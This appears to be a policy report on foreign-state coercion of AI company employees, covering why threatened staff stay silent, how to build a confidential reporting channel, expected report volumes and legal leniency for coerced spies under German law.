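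The Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to fight technology theft, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Six people told The New York Times that the Trump administration later disbanded it, according to IANS. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. Because the strike force prosecuted technology theft rather than protecting families, its closure matters for coercion mainly because companies now have fewer knowledgeable investigators to call.

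Officials who know about a threat may also keep it to themselves. Dorfman and Cadell cite reporting by The New York Times that Trump withheld information for a year about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese operative because he feared harming Nvidia. A company should get to know its local FBI office before it needs help, and shouldn't wait for an official warning to brief its staff. The charges in the Palantir case alone contain enough detail for a first briefing.

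## Why employees do or do not report threats

Employees can learn from a briefing whom to call, but those whose families are under threat may decide that calling is more dangerous than keeping quiet. They have at least six things to fear.

| Fear | What a report could set off | Who has some control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the job or project | The company suspends access while it checks what happened | The employer |
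| Losing a work visa | The job ends, and the right to stay soon ends with it | The employer and the host government |
| Being investigated as a spy | The company or the police go through the employee's messages, money and contacts | The employer and the host government |
| Word getting back to the state | A colleague, an official or a hacker passes on the report | Everyone who handles the report |
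| Harm to relatives | The state punishes the family | The foreign state |
| Not being believed | Nothing happens, and colleagues think the employee is paranoid | Whoever takes the report |

These fears change as the coercion goes on. When an employee first hears from her mother that two officials came to tea, she has done nothing wrong, but she has no proof of a threat. This is the best time for her to report, but also when she is least likely to be believed. Once she has handed over files, she has much better evidence, but a lot of it incriminates her.

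### Being investigated as a spy

The best numbers on fear of investigation come from American universities. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several prosecutions failed, including that of MIT professor Gang Chen. The department dropped the programme's name in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from several states.

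Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States around the time the China Initiative ended. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, 61% of respondents had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. The 2022 preprint reports 1,304 responses. Asked why they were afraid, 67% cited US government investigations and 37% cited retaliation against family, friends or collaborators.

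The survey's sample wasn't random, and scientists who worried about investigations were probably more likely to answer. It also measured fear in general, and AI companies differ from universities. But the answer about grants is still relevant, because a scientist who gives up research money to avoid federal attention is unlikely to call the FBI voluntarily.

Xie and colleagues also used publication records to track where scientists worked. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities may explain some of the rise.

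The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency that funds medical research, ran a separate six-year inquiry into grant recipients' unreported foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* includes interviews with 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years as a direct result, and most said the investigations had harmed their research. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged "unintended consequences" for Asian researchers who may feel targeted, according to *Pandora's Box*.

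These inquiries looked for undeclared contact with Chinese institutions. An employee who reports a threat has to describe contact with a foreign government, and may have to explain why the report is late. Someone who watched a colleague lose a grant over an old affiliation could easily expect the same treatment.

The Initiative has ended, but the reason for worry remains. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to create a similar programme, though the bill didn't become law. In June 2026 an order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, giving foreign researchers at AI companies another example of the government treating people as a risk because of their citizenship.

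### What happened to people who went to the police

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers who have received threats from a state. The nearest evidence comes from exiles and activists. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted for criticising the government. Half said that the harassment had reached their relatives at home. Most had not told the authorities in the country where they lived, because they feared retaliation or doubted that the authorities could help. Several of those who did go to the police said that officers either told them there was no evidence of a crime or never followed up. China calls such allegations groundless.

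Journalists chose these people because they had a story to tell, so the interviews can't show how common silence is. In some cases, the silence can start within the family. Jiang Shengda, a Chinese artist and activist in Paris, learned only days before a protest in May 2024 that secret police had been visiting his parents for months. His parents hadn't told him because they didn't want to worry him. A researcher in his position would have nothing to report until the relatives mentioned the visits.

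*Transnational repression in the UK* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025) followed an inquiry that received 181 written submissions, many from victims. Committee member Alex Sobel summarised its findings in the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Victims described an inconsistent police response. Officers advised some of them to avoid political activity and wrongly referred others to hate crime or diversity officers. Only counter-terrorism officers must take the training on foreign interference.

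AI researchers are most likely to face threats to relatives abroad, and these are the threats police can do least about. The committee found no significant gaps in the criminal law, but the Tackling TNR in the UK Working Group (2025), a coalition of campaigners, replied that laws help only where police can enforce them. It said that law enforcement offers little to Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents whose families overseas are under threat.

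Other groups report similar doubts. In a survey of 72 Uyghurs in democratic countries for the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Your Family Will Suffer*, 44% thought their host government took the intimidation seriously and about 21% thought it would fix the problem. People who spoke to FairSquare, a human rights group, said that having to explain their home country's politics every time they reported an incident put them off reporting the next one. According to a researcher's testimony published by the Government of Canada, interviewees complained of neglect but also thought the government was taking the problem more seriously.

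These findings only partly apply to AI companies. Police can tell an activist to stop posting online, which is bad advice but would at least end the provocation. An AI researcher can do nothing similar short of resigning, because the state wants what the researcher knows or can access. But an AI company has its own reasons to take a threat seriously, and more money to spend on it than a local police force.

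### Word getting back

A report of a threat can reach the state that made it. On 7 May 2026 a London court convicted Peter Wai and Bill Yuen of spying on Hong Kong activists in Britain. Yuen was a manager at Hong Kong's trade office in London. Wai was a British immigration official who used sensitive information from his job, according to Benson's *Transnational Repression of Hongkongers in the UK Is Disturbingly Common*. He had also volunteered as a police constable, according to Amnesty International UK's *Spy case exposes Hong Kong Government’s ‘chilling determination’ to intimidate and harass*. Neither account suggests that he leaked a victim's report, but a Hong Konger who had dealt with the immigration service or the police would have reason to wonder whether he had leaked theirs.

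People other than activists share this worry. Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group, surveyed more than 1,000 Hong Kongers in Britain in March 2026, most of whom probably have no public profile. About two-thirds felt at risk of transnational repression, and 86% said that taking part in public events in Britain endangers relatives in Hong Kong. These figures may be too high, because the group wants tougher measures against China and people who feel threatened may have been keener to respond. Even so, many people who think attending a public event endangers their families will probably feel the same about reporting a threat to the police.

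The risk that a report leaks grows with the number of people who know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 3% with three people and 18% with 20. A report that goes to the security team, a manager, human resources, lawyers and the police can easily reach 20 people.

### When losing the job means losing the visa

Sponsored workers who lose their job may also lose their right to stay in the country. In the United States, the H-1B visa ties a worker to the employer who petitioned for it. If the job ends, the worker has to find another sponsor, change status or leave within a 60-day grace period, which the Trump administration wants to end. A spouse and children whose visas depend on the worker's would have to leave too. The employer often sponsors the worker's application for permanent residence as well, so losing the job can set back a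 process that has already taken years.

Britain's Skilled Worker visa works in much the same way. An employer that stops sponsoring someone must tell the Home Office within ten working days, and the Home Office then normally shortens the worker's stay to 60 days. Some researchers instead hold a Global Talent visa, which doesn't depend on one employer, so they have less to fear from dismissal.

A sponsored worker can face immigration problems without being fired. Unpaid suspension can endanger their status in either country, and a large enough change in duties can require a new application. Hearing "We'll move you to another team while we look into this" would reassure a citizen but might alarm someone on a visa.

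Coerced employees may think silence is much safer than reporting, because leaving their job often means going back to the country that is threatening them. A researcher who reports pressure from Iran, loses her job and can't find another visa sponsor might have to return to Iran, where the officials she reported can question her in person.

Employers can promise not to dismiss people for reporting threats, but they can't promise how immigration officials will respond. Freedom House's *Collaboration and Resistance* found that although many governments warn and protect vulnerable communities, governments still return exiled activists to their home countries despite the danger. An engineer on a sponsored visa may not know of these cases, but has probably heard of colleagues with visa problems.

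The employees who depend on a visa are not the same group that a nationality bar would exclude. A Chinese-born permanent resident who loses a job can stay in the United States, while a French engineer who loses a job on an H-1B can't stay for long. Visa dependence matters most when the employee also has relatives under the coercing state's control or would likely return to territory it controls. Later sections cover immigration remedies, but a company can already find out which of its standard responses to a report would affect an employee's visa.

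### Whether AI staff trust their companies' channels

The evidence from AI companies is mostly about whistleblowing, where an employee accuses the company of wrongdoing. *Call on AI Companies*, from a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, draws on interviews with current and former staff of leading developers. Many interviewees didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

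The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. A few quotations can't show what most staff think, but AIWI has designed a survey of AI insiders that asks about barriers to speaking up, which could show how common these views are.

Some companies have given staff reasons to distrust them. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The Information reports that an unnamed AI company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

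An employee who reports a threat from a foreign state isn't accusing the company of anything, so the company has much less reason to suppress the report than a whistleblower's complaint. But staff who have seen a company punish people for speaking honestly about other matters may not trust it with a report of a threat. Talking to the company's lawyers is especially risky for an employee who has already handed something over, because the lawyers represent the company, which can pass on what the employee said to prosecutors.

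Most people seem to report to their employer first. According to the initiative, three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had initially raised the matter internally. Their complaints concerned financial misconduct and proved sound enough to earn an award, so the proportion may be lower among frightened researchers. It still suggests that a company has a chance to hear about a threat before the police do.

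### Monitoring staff and helping them

Companies now employ specialists to watch their own staff, and some of these specialists may also receive reports of threats. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring employees, according to Constantin. The job includes sensitive interviews, according to the Chinese article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Huxiu, 2026). OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience to look for insider threats using logs, access records and interviews, and to work with law enforcement when necessary.

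There is a good case for having this team take the reports. It can check within minutes whether the employee's account has moved any files, and it may already know that someone approached two colleagues the same month. Victims complain of having to explain a foreign service's methods to the police from scratch, but former intelligence officers will recognise them.

The team's main job is to find culprits, which can discourage employees from reporting threats. Huxiu reports that OpenAI fired three researchers after an investigation into leaks, and an employee who has handed over even an organisation chart has reason to fear the same. The job OpenAI advertised also requires a US government security clearance, which normally requires citizenship. The person who hears about a threat to an employee's parents in Tehran is therefore unlikely to be a foreign national, and may have spent a career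 treating relatives in Tehran as a warning sign.

Huxiu describes security officers recommending checks on people's backgrounds, social lives and finances, as well as lie-detector tests. A lie detector measures signs of stress, and an honest person whose father is in custody will show many of them. US federal law bars most private employers from using the tests, with exceptions that include some theft investigations.

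Suppose that 100 employees across the industry are under threat and 40 of them would report it, including two who are hiding that they have already handed something over. If companies respond to every report by investigating the employee as a suspect, and this halves reports from honest and dishonest employees alike, they will catch one of the two but lose the reports of 19 honest people, who remain under pressure and may eventually give in. The policy makes sense only if catching that one person is worth more than hearing from the 19, which could be true if that person can reach model weights and the others can't.

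A company can't realistically separate support for an employee who reports a threat from the investigation completely, since somebody has to check whether anything has left the network. But it can decide who speaks to the employee first and whether that person also decides on discipline. It can also pause sensitive access for everyone who reports, and tell staff about this precaution beforehand so that a pause doesn't imply guilt. Some employees will still experience a pause as punishment, particularly if a project carries on without them.

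### Where suspicion is justified

Some suspicions prove justified, as with Linwei Ding at Google. The China Initiative's cases included Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, nevertheless concluded that there was "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the Initiative uncovered justified its cost. He found very little evidence that any trade secrets had gone to China early (Thorp 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). He was judging the programme's focus on universities, so his conclusion is weak evidence about companies with secrets worth stealing.

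A victim of coercion can also become a security risk. Court records reported by ICIJ show that Chinese authorities have forced or lured dissidents and members of ethnic minorities into spying on others abroad. A state could tell a coerced employee to make a partial report to learn how the company responds, or a thief who expects to be caught could falsely claim to have been threatened. A company that accepted every report without checking it would be easy to fool.

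The police also have some reason to be cautious about publicity. Dominic Murphy, who led counter-terrorism policing in London, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in May 2025 that he wanted communities to be "alert but not afraid", since transnational repression still seemed relatively rare. According to the transcript, he said the police lacked "the ability to give people the confidence to report to us", and he didn't think a shortage of powers was the main obstacle. He wanted people to know that reporting would not increase the risk to themselves or their families.

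*Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses the allegations around Nvidia's chief executive. It argues that "reasonable scrutiny" isn't "a finding of compromise", and that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation isn't evidence of stolen technology. An employee who reports a threat has supplied evidence of an attempt. The company should check whether anything was taken, but the report counts in the employee's favour, because someone working willingly for a foreign state would usually have no reason to report a threat.

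### What gets people to report

Most advice on encouraging reports is based on what victims say discouraged them. That is a sensible place to start, but removing an obstacle that people mention doesn't necessarily make them more likely to report.

| Practice | Evidence that it raises reporting |
|---|---|
| A quick, simple way to report | Staff kept using a button for suspicious emails throughout a 15-month phishing study, though reporting an email carries little personal risk |
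| Briefing staff on threats | Warnings made staff less likely to hand over their keys in one experiment, which did not measure reporting |
| Training whoever takes the report | Victims complain about untrained police; no comparison with trained ones |
| A dedicated hotline | The committee recommends one; Murphy preferred the police numbers that people already know |
| Keeping the reporter's identity secret | Fear of retaliation is a common reason for silence; effect unmeasured |
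| Separating support from discipline | Assumed |
| Promising that a report won't cost someone a job or visa | Assumed |

An organisation can easily mistake training activity for results. British police had viewed the online courses on state threats about 80,000 times by May 2025, which Murphy thought wasn't enough. Even a much higher count wouldn't measure whether more victims were coming forward.

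The last two practices have the least evidence behind them, but they address fears that an employer can do something about, and they are inexpensive to try. To judge whether they work, a company could anonymously ask all staff whether they would tell it about a threat to a relative and what would stop them, then ask again after changing the rules. A count of reports would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean either more threats or more trust. The company shouldn't ask for nationality or visa status in the same survey, since in a small team those answers could identify the person who gave them.

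## Setting up a confidential channel for reporting approaches

Employees under pressure from a foreign state need someone they can safely tell. A company that sets up a reporting channel has to decide what staff should report, who receives the reports, how staff can reach that person unobserved, and what happens to the information afterwards. American defence contractors have worked under reporting rules for years, so their experience is the closest available test of how such a channel works.

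### What staff should report

People with US security clearances must report certain contacts and approaches under Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD-3), which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in June 2017. It covers anyone with access to classified information or a sensitive government position, including contractors' employees. They must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and any attempt to get classified or legally protected information from them through blackmail, coercion, enticement or elicitation (drawing it out in conversation). Those who don't report can lose their clearance. SEAD-3 does not apply to an AI researcher with no clearance, even one who works with model weights every day.

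An AI company could write similar duties into its contracts, but the SEAD-3 threshold for reporting strangers is too high. In 2026 a woman approached a Google engineer at a New York gym, and under that threshold he would probably not have had to report her. She is not known to have asked for anything except lunch, but Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. According to IANS, he spoke to The New York Times anonymously and a second person confirmed his account. It isn't public how long Google took to answer him, or whether it warned other staff or told the FBI.

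In other ways SEAD-3 requires too much. Staff must report continuing close relationships with foreign nationals, seek approval for private trips abroad, and report colleagues for signs that they might be unreliable, such as heavy debt, alcohol abuse or mental health problems. At an AI company, an engineer from Shanghai would have to declare her parents and many of her friends, while most American-born colleagues would have little to declare. If the police arrested her father, a colleague might report her as unstable.

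It is simpler to ask staff to report anything that feels wrong and to let the person who receives the report sort it.

| Kind of report | Example | First response | Who knows the reporter's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd contact | A new gym friend asks a lot about work and suggests lunch | Reply the same day, check within a week | The receiver |
| Targeted approach | A stranger offers paid advice work on an unpublished method and wants it kept quiet | Call within a day, then warn others who may meet the same person | The receiver |
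| Pressure on relatives | Officials visit an employee's parents and ask about her job | Talk within hours, by a route she chooses | The receiver and whoever arranges help for the family |
| Open threat or demand | A caller wants a file by Friday | Call back at once, at any hour | Those above, a lawyer and the person who can change access |

The receiver should rank reports by how much harm would follow if they were true. Most official visits to an employee's parents may be routine, but the company loses only a few hours by looking into a harmless one.

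If reporting were compulsory, an employee could report a colleague's friend or a flattering stranger without seeming disloyal or paranoid. But an employee who waited a week out of fear would have broken a rule, which would give the state something else to hold over them. A company that requires reports should promise not to punish employees just for reporting late.

### Who receives the report

How much a receiver can keep confidential depends mostly on whom they work for.

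| Receiver | What they can keep confidential | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Little from the company, and nothing from a court that orders disclosure | Can check logs at once and connect reports | Also investigates staff |
| Named officer outside the reporting line | The name, from managers and colleagues but not from a court | Can arrange help without starting an investigation | Still a company employee |
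| Independent lawyer acting for the employee | Almost everything | Can explain the consequences before the employee decides | Cannot check logs or protect systems |
| Outside body, such as a hotline firm | The name, under its contract, unless a court orders disclosure | Could notice the same stranger at several companies | Knows little about the company |

A named officer might run the channel and report directly to the board, so that no manager can demand to know who used it. But US courts have generally refused to give conversations with such officers the legal privilege that protects conversations with lawyers.

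Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. Talking to the company's own lawyers is therefore risky for an employee, because the company can waive the privilege. If the company pays for a lawyer whose client is the employee, only the employee can waive it. That lawyer still can't help the employee commit a crime, and in most states may disclose confidences to prevent a death.

A non-profit that took reports for several AI developers could notice that the same person had approached engineers at two of them. No such organization appears to exist, and if one did, it would have to contact the developer concerned before anyone could suspend an account.

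It is probably best for employees to report approaches to a named officer, with an employee's lawyer as the alternative. The officer can ask the security team to check ten accounts for unusual transfers without saying which one belongs to the reporter. If the check finds something, the officer will have to identify the account so that the team can pause its access, and staff should know this in advance.

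The officer is also an obvious target for state coercion because they know who is vulnerable. The company should appoint a deputy who can take reports independently, and neither should be able to open the other's files alone.

US government guidance involves far more people. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) recommends that agencies set up their programmes with a working group from security, counterintelligence, information technology, human resources and law enforcement, plus inspectors, lawyers, and privacy and whistleblower officials. The Task Force also stresses that staff must see the programme as fair and careful with their reputations. A group like this is good for writing the rules, because the privacy and whistleblower officials can object to intrusive ones. But it shouldn't read individual reports, because every extra reader makes a leak more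 likely.

### Reaching the receiver unobserved

A state that has threatened an employee may have access to their phone or demand to inspect it. A dedicated reporting app is a bad idea because its icon alone could give the employee away. If the reporting number is printed on the back of every staff badge, employees can find it without leaving a search history, and carrying it raises no suspicion because everyone does.

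Staff should also have a routine reason to visit the person who receives reports. If the same office replaces lost badges, colleagues who see someone walk in won't learn much. Calendar entries should give the routine reason too, since assistants and AI search tools may read them.

An employee who suspects a colleague or the company's network can call the outside lawyer from a borrowed phone. Employees who are abroad should assume that local networks aren't private, and it may be safer for them to wait until they have left the country to report, unless someone is in immediate danger. Duress signals are for people who can't safely make any call.

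The channel should accept anonymous reports. It can give callers a code number and a time to call back for an answer. This works well for reports of unusual contacts, but if a researcher's family is being threatened, the company needs to know who they are to help them.

### What to record and who can read it

SEAD-3 has a sensible list of what to record about an attempt at coercion: the date, what happened, how the person behind it made contact, any email address they used, the information they wanted, and the background and current state of the matter. An AI company can also record what the employee has access to. It should leave out nationality and visa status unless the employee wants help that depends on them. The person taking the report shouldn't ask whether the employee has already handed anything over until the employee knows how the company will treat the answer.

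Under SEAD-3, agencies must automate and centralise reports as far as practicable. That makes patterns easier to find but also creates a list of people whom a state has tried to recruit or threaten. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

An AI company can split reports of approaches into two files. The first describes the approaches, and analysts can search it. The second holds the names and is kept on a machine with no network connection. The company can delete names after a couple of years unless the matter is still open or a court case requires it to keep them.

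SEAD-3 also lets reports count against the people who make them. Agencies share relevant information with security, insider-threat and law enforcement officials, and tell other agencies with a direct interest about anything that might affect a person's clearance. A contractor's employee who reports blackmail is therefore providing information that can be used to judge their fitness for the job. An AI company can do better by keeping reports out of personnel files and away from managers.

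### What the reporter hears back

Google's security team set a good example when it replied to the engineer by telling him what it believed and how sure it was. An employee who hears nothing back may decide that the report was a nuisance and not report the next approach.

The receiver can acknowledge a report the same day and, within a week, explain what the company has checked, even if it has found nothing. After that, a monthly update until the case closes should be enough. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, similarly requires large AI developers in the state to give monthly updates to staff who use an anonymous internal process to report certain catastrophic risks.

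The company sometimes can't share what it knows, for example because the FBI has asked it not to. The receiver should then tell the employee that there is something they can't discuss and give a date for the next conversation. The receiver should reply by the route the employee chose, because the state could read a sympathetic email.

### When to tell the authorities

Under the industrial security rules, security staff at contractors with clearances must send suspicious contact reports to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The contractors must also write to the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at their sites.

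Other American companies generally have no duty to report someone else's crime, though actively concealing a serious federal crime is itself a crime. Their reporting duties mostly begin once something has left the company. A listed company, which Anthropic became in November 2026, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly count as an incident, but a threat to an employee probably wouldn't. Government contracts and foreign laws can add duties, so a lawyer should list the company's duties before the first report arrives.

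Where the law doesn't require the company to report an approach to the authorities, the employee should normally decide whether to report it, because they know best what a police inquiry might lead to at home. The company may need to override them if someone's life is in danger or if model weights are about to leave the company. It should tell staff about these exceptions beforehand, since a person who takes reports and promises complete secrecy may have to break that promise.

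The FBI may know about similar approaches at other companies, and only the government can arrange some kinds of protection. But companies don't always feel they get much in return. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, while some executives say the help is often one-sided. The largest developers have people who know the agencies well. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a CIA deputy director, according to Constantin. Smaller developers will probably depend on a local FBI field office.

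A company can often report an approach to the FBI without naming the employee, by giving the stranger's description, phone number and online accounts. Agents may still ask for the name and can get a court order for it, so whoever received the report should warn the employee before calling the FBI.

The receiver and an outside lawyer should decide together and record their reasons. The chief executive shouldn't have a veto, because former FBI officials have described companies playing down suspected espionage to protect their business.

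### Whether whistleblower laws protect a report

Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports being threatened. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that California's main whistleblower statute protects only disclosures about violations of the law. A foreign official's threat may well be illegal, but the statute was not written with such threats in mind, and an employee might have to persuade a court that it applied. The statute would not cover a report of an odd conversation at a gym, because such a conversation breaks no law.

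The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who report, to the company or the government, security vulnerabilities that could let a foreign country steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. An employee who reports that a state is threatening her and that she can copy the weights without anyone's help would probably be describing such a vulnerability. The bill might not protect a colleague who reports that her brother is in custody if she has no sensitive access. It would also prevent companies from using contracts to waive these rights. The bill was still before Congress when Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025.

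SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers, but few threats against individuals would qualify. A company that wants its staff to be able to rely on protection when they report approaches should therefore write it into their contracts.

### How many reports to expect

The contractor system provides the only large set of figures on reported approaches, and they need careful reading. For fiscal 2025, IANS gives totals of more than 22,000 reports and roughly 2,900 incidents, or about 13 incidents per 100 reports. The previous count had more than 2,700 incidents, or about 8 per 100 reports.

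Officials gave other figures in August 2025. David Cattler, then DCSA's director, said the agency had received more than 32,000 reports "last year" and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). DVIDS, the US military's media service, carried the same figures. The next day, Vergun (2025), in *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, quoted another DCSA official, Matthew Redding, who spoke of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. Across all these versions, the share of reports considered serious or credible ranges from 8% to 17%.

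| Fiscal year | Reports | Judged to matter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,026, counted after sifting | Not comparable | DCSA |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" | HSToday |
| 2024 (probably) | More than 32,000 | 2,700 to 4,000 | IANS, ALXnow |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 | IANS |

Cattler's "last year" most naturally means fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. In January 2026 DCSA (2026) announced what it called its 2025 report, but the announcement gives only percentages, so the totals for fiscal 2025 come from IANS's account.

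The apparent jump after 2018 is partly due to the two years' figures counting different things. For 2018, DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counts only reports in which the agency saw at least an even chance that someone, "regardless of nationality", had sought unauthorised access or tried to compromise a cleared employee. The 2021 figure, from the trade publication HSToday, covers all reports received. Several reports can also concern one incident, so the 13% isn't exactly the share of reports that were correct.

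Between the last two counts, reports fell by nearly a third while identified incidents rose slightly. These totals could mean that contractors stopped forwarding obvious junk or that staff grew tired of reporting.

If about a million contractor employees hold clearances, the fiscal 2025 rate is 22 reports per 1,000 people. At that rate, an AI company with 3,000 staff would receive 66 reports a year and have about nine real incidents. The true numbers could be quite different. Job applications were the most common method in DCSA's January announcement, at 28% of reported attempts, and recruiters would notice many of those. But a leading AI developer is probably a more attractive target than an average contractor. At five times the rate, it would receive 330 reports and have about 43 real incidents.

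If reports take three hours on average, 66 a year would take about 200 hours and 330 would take about 1,000. A trained officer and a deputy could handle either number. A single open threat could take weeks, which is another reason to have two people.

The harmless reports are worth the time they take to handle. Suppose the company introduced a demanding form that halved the 66 reports but also discouraged two of the nine employees who had real approaches to report. The company would save about 100 hours a year but miss two approaches by a foreign state.

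### How channels fail

DCSA's workload shows how quickly a reporting channel can fill up. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, includes staff numbers for DCSA's field offices. Dividing the reports DCSA received by these numbers gives about 75 reports per field employee in fiscal 2021, 109 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. These staff also inspect contractors' sites, and DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in 2025.

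GAO found that DCSA had not developed the analytic tools its field staff need to spot regional trends. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff, and participants in every group complained that a centre DCSA had set up partly to relieve them had too few staff. GAO didn't measure how long suspicious contact reports wait for an answer, so these findings are only indirect evidence that reports go unread.

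| Failure | How it happens | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Reports outgrow the receivers' time | How long the slowest tenth of reporters wait for a first reply |
| Silence from staff | People forget or distrust the channel | Reports per 1,000 staff, and the share of test approaches that staff report |
| Silence from the company | Receivers close cases without telling anyone | The share of reporters who get an answer within a week |
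| Gossip | Too many people learn the name | The number of people who open each file, and planted details that resurface |
| Use in appraisals | Managers find out who reported | Promotions and project moves compared with those of similar colleagues |

Management of a 3,000-person company should treat a quarter without reports as a sign that the channel is broken rather than as good news. If reports arrive at random, such a quarter would almost never happen at 66 reports a year, and would happen only about 8% of the time at ten a year. This test doesn't work for a single team of 100 people, which would have no reports in 58% of quarters even at the higher rate.

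The test approaches that measure how well briefings work can also help estimate how many real approaches go unreported. If staff report two of every ten tests and the channel receives reports of nine real approaches a year, the actual number may be about 45. It could be higher, since a good intelligence officer is probably harder to notice than a tester.

A company can check for leaks by having a volunteer file a report with a harmless invented detail, such as a conference that doesn't exist. If a colleague later mentions the conference, someone who handled the report has leaked it. If each handler is given a different detail, the company can tell who it was.

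Unfair appraisals are the hardest failure to detect. If 66 people report in a year and the company normally promotes 20% of staff, about 13 of them would be promoted under fair treatment, but chance could easily produce anything from seven to 19. Only a severe penalty would show up in one year's figures, so the company should combine several years. An outside auditor should make the comparison, because it requires a list of everyone who reported. People who reported threats to relatives may fare worse than those who reported odd strangers, but there will be too few of them for statistics to help, so the auditor will need to ask them how they were treated.

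## Amnesty and no-fault disclosure

Staff will use a reporting channel only if they know what will happen to them afterwards, which depends largely on what they have already done. No-fault disclosure covers people who report an approach or threat, while an amnesty covers those who have already broken a rule or law.

### Four situations

| What has happened | Example | What the employer can promise | What only a prosecutor or statute can give |
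|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | A stranger offers paid advice work | No discipline | Very little, because receiving an offer is not a crime |
| A threat, and the employee refused | Officials visit her parents, and she sends nothing | Job, pay and visa sponsorship continue | Certainty, if she pretended to agree |
| The employee gave something minor | An organisation chart | No dismissal or lawsuit | Protection from prosecution |
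| The employee gave something serious | A training recipe or model weights | Pay and a lawyer during the inquiry, and a letter to prosecutors | Protection from prison |

An employee who was only contacted, or who refused a threat, needs little protection from prosecution. Someone who said yes to get out of a frightening meeting needs more, because in the United States agreeing to steal trade secrets can become a conspiracy once anyone in on the agreement takes a step towards the theft. This is one reason briefings should tell staff to play for time without agreeing.

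The employer should decide in advance what counts as minor, because a frightened employee can't be expected to guess. An organisation chart probably qualifies, but even a short list of colleagues with relatives abroad doesn't.

An employer can promise not to sue or press for prosecution, but it can't promise to hide a crime. It may have to answer a court order or tell investors about a theft, and in some places it is an offence to agree to conceal a crime in return for something. The promise is therefore most useful to people who have done nothing wrong, and becomes less useful the more someone has to confess.

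### The German rule

German law specifically addresses people whom a foreign state has pressed into spying. Section 98 of the criminal code punishes anyone who works for a foreign power to obtain or pass on state secrets, or who offers to. The penalty is normally up to five years in prison, but under subsection 2 a court may reduce or waive it if the offender voluntarily stops and tells an authority what they know.

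The same subsection bars the court from imposing any penalty under that section if the foreign power or its intermediary pressed the offender into the activity, and the offender voluntarily stops and immediately discloses what they know. The official English translation uses "forced", but the German word, *gedrängt*, is closer to "pressed" or "urged". The statute doesn't mention death or injury, so a threat to a brother's job could be enough.

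Most AI researchers would be more likely to fall under section 99, which covers working for a foreign intelligence service against Germany and adopts the same leniency. *Geheimdienstliche Agententätigkeit (§ 99 StGB)* (2006), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that parliament created the offence in 1968 to cover all spying, whether or not the information was secret. Parliament reasoned that a service can assemble a valuable picture from harmless pieces. Critics have cited a case in which a sacristan told an East German his church's opening hours. A researcher who gave a foreign service an organisation chart could easily be covered.

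The paper also explains that a scientist is only a victim, not an offender, when a foreign service extracts information from them through normal professional contact. The same is generally true of someone who answers questions under interrogation. A person becomes an offender when they realize the contact is espionage, or accept that it may be, and actively cooperate. Even a single act can be enough.

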